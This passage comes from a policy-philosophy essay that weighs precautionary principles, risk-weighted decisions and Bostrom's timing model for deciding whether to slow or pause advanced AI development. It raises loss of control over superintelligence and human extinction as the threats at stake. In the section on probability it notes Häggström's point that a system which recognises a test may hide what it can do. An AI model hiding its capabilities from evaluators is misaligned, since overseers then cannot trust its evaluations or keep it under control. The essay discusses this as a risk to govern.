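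Some economists would say that the RCPP never applies, because uncertainty in Knight's sense does not exist. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein accepts that people's choices suggest such numbers, but he says the same is true of his two Labradors' choices when they hear a mysterious noise. It does not follow that the numbers are worth acting on. If someone draws a ball from an urn without knowing how many of the 250 balls are blue and how many are green, her willingness to bet on blue is no evidence of what is in the urn.

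Sunstein is more sympathetic to the claim that uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, and sometimes they can decide without any. For example, if a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it, and they don't need maximin to reach that decision. Sunstein concedes that this may confine Gardiner's argument to exotic cases, but he adds that we are living with some of them.

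The RCPP also contains a tension, because it requires a chooser to know that an outcome is realistic while lacking reliable probabilities for it. But as Sunstein notes, anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic has assigned it at least a rough probability. The same seems true of someone who accepts an outcome as realistic, since she presumably thinks its probability is more than negligible.

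The RCPP is probably best read as requiring that probabilities be doubtful, not that they be completely absent. Gardiner's 2004 wording allows this, since it covers people who "lack, or have good reason to doubt" the relevant information. If glaciologists think the chance that an ice sheet will collapse is between 1 and 20 per cent, but cannot narrow it further, they know enough to take the collapse seriously but not enough for a useful calculation of expected value. Resnik goes further and separates plausibility from probability altogether. According to Rechnitzer, he would judge a threat by factors such as whether the hypothesis is coherent, how much it explains and whether there are precedents for it.

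This explains what the realism condition means, but not how much evidence is enough to meet it. Any cut-off also faces Buchak's objection that, under principles with thresholds, a small difference in circumstances can lead to very different policies. Under the RCPP, a catastrophe that falls just short of realistic is ignored, but a slight increase in its credibility can make it determine the policy.

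### Other foundations for precaution

Gardiner claims that his principle matches our intuitions about some core cases of precaution, including the main environmental ones. The philosopher Mariam Thalos rejects this in *There is no core to precaution* (2009), arguing that a handful of practices from navigation match those intuitions better. She also denies that anyone can rank such practices as weaker or stronger. People do take precautions without using maximin. A ship's captain can slow down in fog and post a lookout without comparing the worst outcomes of every possible course. But Gardiner could accept this and still defend the RCPP as an account of one reasonable kind of precaution, such as buying insurance.

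Buchak drops maximin but still argues that a rational person may give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify, while also giving some weight to better ones. She illustrates this with a simplified choice between two climate policies. The outcomes are for future people, and the last two columns are derived from her numbers.

| Policy | Value if drastic warming occurs | Value otherwise | Probability of drastic warming | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
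|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow emissions | −10,000 | 500 | 0.05 | −25 | −764 |
| Limit emissions | −10,000 | 0 | 0.01 | −100 | −248 |

Expected value favours allowing emissions. To find the risk-weighted value, Buchak replaces the probability of the better outcome with a smaller weight, here the probability raised to the power 2.5. If emissions are allowed, the weight on avoiding drastic warming falls from 0.95 to about 0.88, which leaves about 0.12 for the disaster. If emissions are limited, the disaster gets a weight of about 0.025. Limiting emissions then has the higher risk-weighted value. Maximin cannot distinguish between the policies, because limiting emissions makes the disaster less likely but no less bad.

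Buchak's method also limits how much value we may give up for precaution. With these numbers, a person who weighs risks this way would give up at most about 1,030 units of value in the good outcome to get the lower risk, compared with about 420 for someone who maximises expected value.

Individuals may reasonably differ in how cautious they are, so Buchak needs a reason to impose this much caution on a whole society. She argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we do not know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. For example, a driver whose seatbelts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but she does not need it to fix the belts first and arrive late. Future people would suffer most from drastic warming, and they cannot give us permission to risk it.

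In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak distinguishes risk-avoidance from *ambiguity aversion*, which means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable when nobody can state them precisely. She argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. Gardiner's argument is closer to ambiguity aversion, because it depends on the chooser lacking reliable probabilities. Buchak's calculation, by contrast, needs probabilities, and in the 2019 article she leaves open how a group should proceed when they are imprecise or its members disagree about them. She suggests that if every model gives a disaster at least some minimum probability, precaution may be the better choice under all of them, even though their exact figures differ.

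## Applying the two views to slowing advanced AI

A slowdown is any policy that delays the development or release of more capable AI, from a pause that ends when developers meet a safety standard to a permanent ban. Supporters fear that companies will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and lose control of it, and that everyone might die as a result. Opponents point to the cures and wealth that the same systems might bring.

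In his 2024 article on uncertainty, Sunstein gives weight to both. He asks how likely AI is to cause horrific harm within 50 years, offers 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent as possible answers, and sees no basis for choosing among them. He writes that if there is a case for aggressive measures against the dangers of AI, one reason is that those dangers may be catastrophic and nobody can say how probable the worst outcomes are. He also distrusts the argument that AI will do no horrific harm because earlier inventions did none.

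Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Without probabilities, a regulator can still reject a ban if even the lowest estimate of a technology's benefits exceeds its costs. She cannot do so if the possible costs run from nothing to human extinction and the possible benefits from nothing to $2 trillion, and Sunstein has no formula for that case. He ends by naming AI among the dangers that can make strong protective measures reasonable, and says "well, so be it" if we take too many precautions.

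These statements are compatible if a strong measure can reduce the danger without eliminating the worst case, as a short pause might. Sunstein does not say which measures he has in mind. His later book on AI, *Imperfect Oracle*, which he discussed on Scaling Laws' *Cass Sunstein on What AI Can and Cannot Do* (2025), deals instead with when people should trust algorithms over their own judgement.

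### Probability and realism

Gardiner's conditions offer a more definite test. The first, that nobody has reliable probabilities, seems to hold, because views of the risk differ so widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström puts the risk well into double-digit percentages. At the other extreme, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, as saying that such scenarios had "no basis in reality".

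Better testing might narrow this range, but Häggström doubts it. No finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet after release, and a system that recognises a test may hide what it can do. If he is right, people cannot count on research to turn this uncertainty into risk before they have to decide.

The realism condition requires a credible threat. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the bar for credibility should be lower when the possible harm is greater, so a more disastrous failure must be more improbable before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out the species. He was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday.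 He thought a modest case was enough to raise the danger and that the editors needed a very strong one to dismiss it.

Others want more evidence before governments act. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) favours restrictions aimed at "specific measurable risks" over broad ones motivated by hypothetical risks, partly for fear that broad restrictions would concentrate power in a few hands. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, criticises people who called for "extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them.

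Anyone who demands measurable risks is rejecting Gardiner's principle, which exists for dangers that nobody can measure. Someone who accepts the principle needs only enough evidence to take the danger seriously, and the warnings of many leading AI researchers seem to provide it. But Price's low threshold also admits improbable disasters that slowing AI might cause, which is less convenient for supporters of a slowdown.

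### The cost of delay

The care-little condition is harder to meet. A one-year pause would only postpone a cure for cancer, but people who died of cancer during that year would never receive it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) on such losses. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

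His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have on average 40 years left. If the launch goes well, they would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumed lifespan. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

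Bostrom also models a danger that shrinks as safety research advances, because a choice between launching now and never launching tells us little about a temporary slowdown. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate today, *m₁* the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. His formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*). With his death rates and research that cuts the risk by a tenth each year, this threshold is about 19 per cent. People who start with a risk of 50 per cent should wait about nine years, those who start at 20 per cent about eight months, and those who start at 5 per cent not at all. At a risk of 15 per cent, another year of research would remove about 1.5 percentage points of risk, but about 2.5 per cent of people would die of other causes during that year.

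Bostrom then lets the pace of safety research vary over time. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to deploy, because researchers can then study the actual system. In many versions of this model, the best policy is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. The most detailed recent argument about the harm of delay therefore opposes a ban and a long early pause, but often supports a short pause once a system is ready to deploy.

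In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, while a delay of a few years would not. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but he notes that his 2003 paper found that, when future generations are counted, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. A reply in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* defends counting only living people as a way to study one part of a more complex moral view.

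Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's calculation reflects what living people want. He expects that an average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question mad rather than answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. Bostrom grants that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and when he builds this reluctance into the model, the recommended waits grow somewhat longer. This change doesn't address Häggström's further objection that nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

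Most serious estimates of the danger fall between Bostrom's limit of 97 per cent and Price's of one in 10 million. Two people could agree that the risk is 10 per cent and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because one counts expected years of life and the other asks what risk to the whole species is tolerable. Better forecasts would not settle that dispute, but they would matter more for deciding how long to pause, since in the timing model the waits for a 5 per cent risk and a 50 per cent risk differ by nine years.

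A short pause meets the care-little condition at best in part. Most people would lose little, but those who are old or seriously ill might lose everything, and Bostrom points out that they have the most reason to want an early launch. Aldred's reading of the condition, on which no gain could make up for the possible loss, is not much help when either choice could lead to deaths. A defender of the pause could reply that extinction would kill the old and the ill too. This reply is good if the pause is short and likely to make the launch safer, but it weakens with each year of delay.

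A permanent ban fails the condition unless AI turns out to have little to offer. It would give up all the later benefits of advanced AI, and almost everyone cares about benefits such as a cure for every disease. It may also fail to secure an acceptable minimum. Bostrom warns that a tightly enforced global ban could lead towards a totalitarian system, and that people would still face dangers from other technologies. A temporary slowdown whose worst result is delayed cures and slower growth leaves people roughly where they are now, which most of them can accept. Gardiner's principle therefore gives very little support to a ban, but some support to a pause that could not itself end in catastrophe.

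### When both options could end in extinction

That proviso decides what maximin recommends. Suppose that continuing at full speed could lead to human extinction.

| Assumption about slowing | Worst outcome of continuing | Worst outcome of slowing | Maximin permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It costs only medical and economic gains | Extinction | Later cures and slower growth | Slowing only |
| It could also end in extinction | Extinction | Extinction | Either option |

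Slowing AI might lead to extinction in at least two ways. A pandemic that better AI would have stopped, perhaps from an engineered virus, could kill everyone. Or a careful developer could pause while a less careful one takes the lead and builds the dangerous system anyway. Bostrom adds that if hardware kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended, which could be riskier than steady progress.

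In a tie of this kind, maximin permits both options, so a government can follow it and choose between them on other grounds. This differs from the paralysis Sunstein found in strong precaution, which forbids both. But maximin doesn't help the government decide which option to choose. Gardiner's principle doesn't help either, because slowing no longer secures a minimum the government can accept.

She might start by asking whether both routes to extinction are realistic. For the pandemic to count against a two-year pause, it would have to be able to kill everyone, strike during the delay, and be something the delayed AI could have stopped. The careless rival is more plausible, since Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its competitors. But on Price's view even a small chance of extinction deserves attention, so she may still need to consider the pandemic.

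She could also ask which option makes extinction more likely. Maximin doesn't take probability into account, so the options would count as equal even if continuing carried a one in ten chance of extinction and slowing one in a thousand. She may not need figures to break the tie. If she has good reason to think a pause would make extinction less likely, and little reason to think the opposite, that favours the pause. People who expect the less careful developer to win will rank the options the other way.

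When options have similar downsides, Sunstein suggests choosing the one with the much better upside. This counts heavily against a permanent ban, which gives up the best outcomes of AI forever. It counts only slightly against a short pause, because most of the benefits would still arrive, and it could favour the pause if safety research makes those benefits more likely.

The minister may also be able to design a slowdown with a better worst case. Bostrom compares three kinds. A leading company can use its lead for extra safety work, and this pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government can impose a moratorium, but an exemption for national security might push development into the military. An international prohibition with effective inspections deals best with the careless rival, but it is the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom mentions a more limited agreement, in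 which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. If such an agreement also did not restrict medical and pandemic-defence systems, the case might again belong in the first row of the table.

### One release or a hundred

The choice so far has been whether to slow AI as a whole, but companies and regulators usually decide about one system at a time. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that precaution can give opposite answers in the two cases. She draws on Johanna Thoma's work in *Time for caution* (2022) on risks that build up over many decisions. A single release may add so little danger that a precautionary principle never applies, while its benefits are considerable. The same principle may call for caution about the whole series of releases, and it leaves open whether to evaluate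 each release or the series.

Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each new AI system carries a 0.1 per cent chance, independent of the others. Each release is well below her limit, so she approves them all. The chance that 100 releases cause no catastrophe is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5 per cent. The combined risk exceeds her 1 per cent limit at the eleventh release.

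Häggström gives the same warning about a more generous limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a risk of up to 2 per cent that AI development causes extinction, given that AI might also save us from other dangers. If companies applied that limit separately to each release, and each carried an independent 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

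The regulator could instead set her 1 per cent limit for the whole series, which would allow each of 100 releases a risk of about 0.01 per cent. But she would have to know how many releases were coming and divide the limit among competing companies, and nobody can measure risks that small. She would also have to keep counting risks that had already passed. After 50 safe releases, the next one again adds only 0.1 per cent, and it is tempting to restart the count from zero. Thoma argues that a precautionary principle has to govern choices over time, but that people who disregard past risks will often fail to follow it. Vague thresholds make this worse because no single release clearly crosses them.

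In some cases the danger may build up across many releases. Vredenburgh compares AI spreading through the economy and government to banks gradually reducing their cash reserves. Each reduction seemed harmless, but together they left the financial system unable to withstand a shock. She suggests stress tests for whole social systems, like those central banks now use. She is pessimistic about whether politicians will think far enough ahead to ban powerful AI.

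The scope of a delay affects both the danger it avoids and the benefits it gives up, and both matter under Gardiner's principle. Delaying one release by three months gives up little, but the danger avoided may look too small to be realistic. Stopping all further releases avoids a danger that is easy to take seriously, but gives up benefits people care about a great deal. A supporter of precaution should not compare the danger of the whole series with the benefits lost in one short delay, and an opponent should not compare the danger of one release with the benefits lost by stopping them all. A fair comparison is between policies of the same scope, such as releasing the whole series as planned and releasing it more slowly with more safety work.

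### The argument from international law

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from the Rio Declaration and later treaties that extended precaution from the environment to public health, and conclude that precaution is now a general principle of international law. They also cite a 2011 opinion in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to a state's duty of due diligence wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They read the right to life as requiring states to prevent threats to life from private companies as well as from their own officials.

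They respond to critics who cite *Laws of Fear* as a reason not to regulate by pointing out that the book also proposes the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. This is a fair reading of the book, though in 2024 Sunstein put more emphasis on what people would lose by eliminating the worst-case scenarios from AI.

The legal argument is contestable, and Druzin and colleagues cite several authorities against parts of it. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applies only to the environment. The International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty in question. That ruling counts against Druzin and colleagues' most demanding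 proposal, which is to keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible harms. A weaker duty to assess the danger and cooperate with other states is easier to defend, but a government could fulfil it without slowing AI.

The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote as an opponent, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present. He argues that the benefits are certain and the danger is disputed, so governments should wait until regulators know more. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that precautionary frameworks suit older data-driven systems better than large language models, and recommends rules for specific applications instead. McGinnis's advice to wait conflicts with the Rio wording if uncertainty is the only reason for waiting. But that wording requires only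 cost-effective measures, so he could still argue that a slowdown would not be cost-effective because of the benefits lost.
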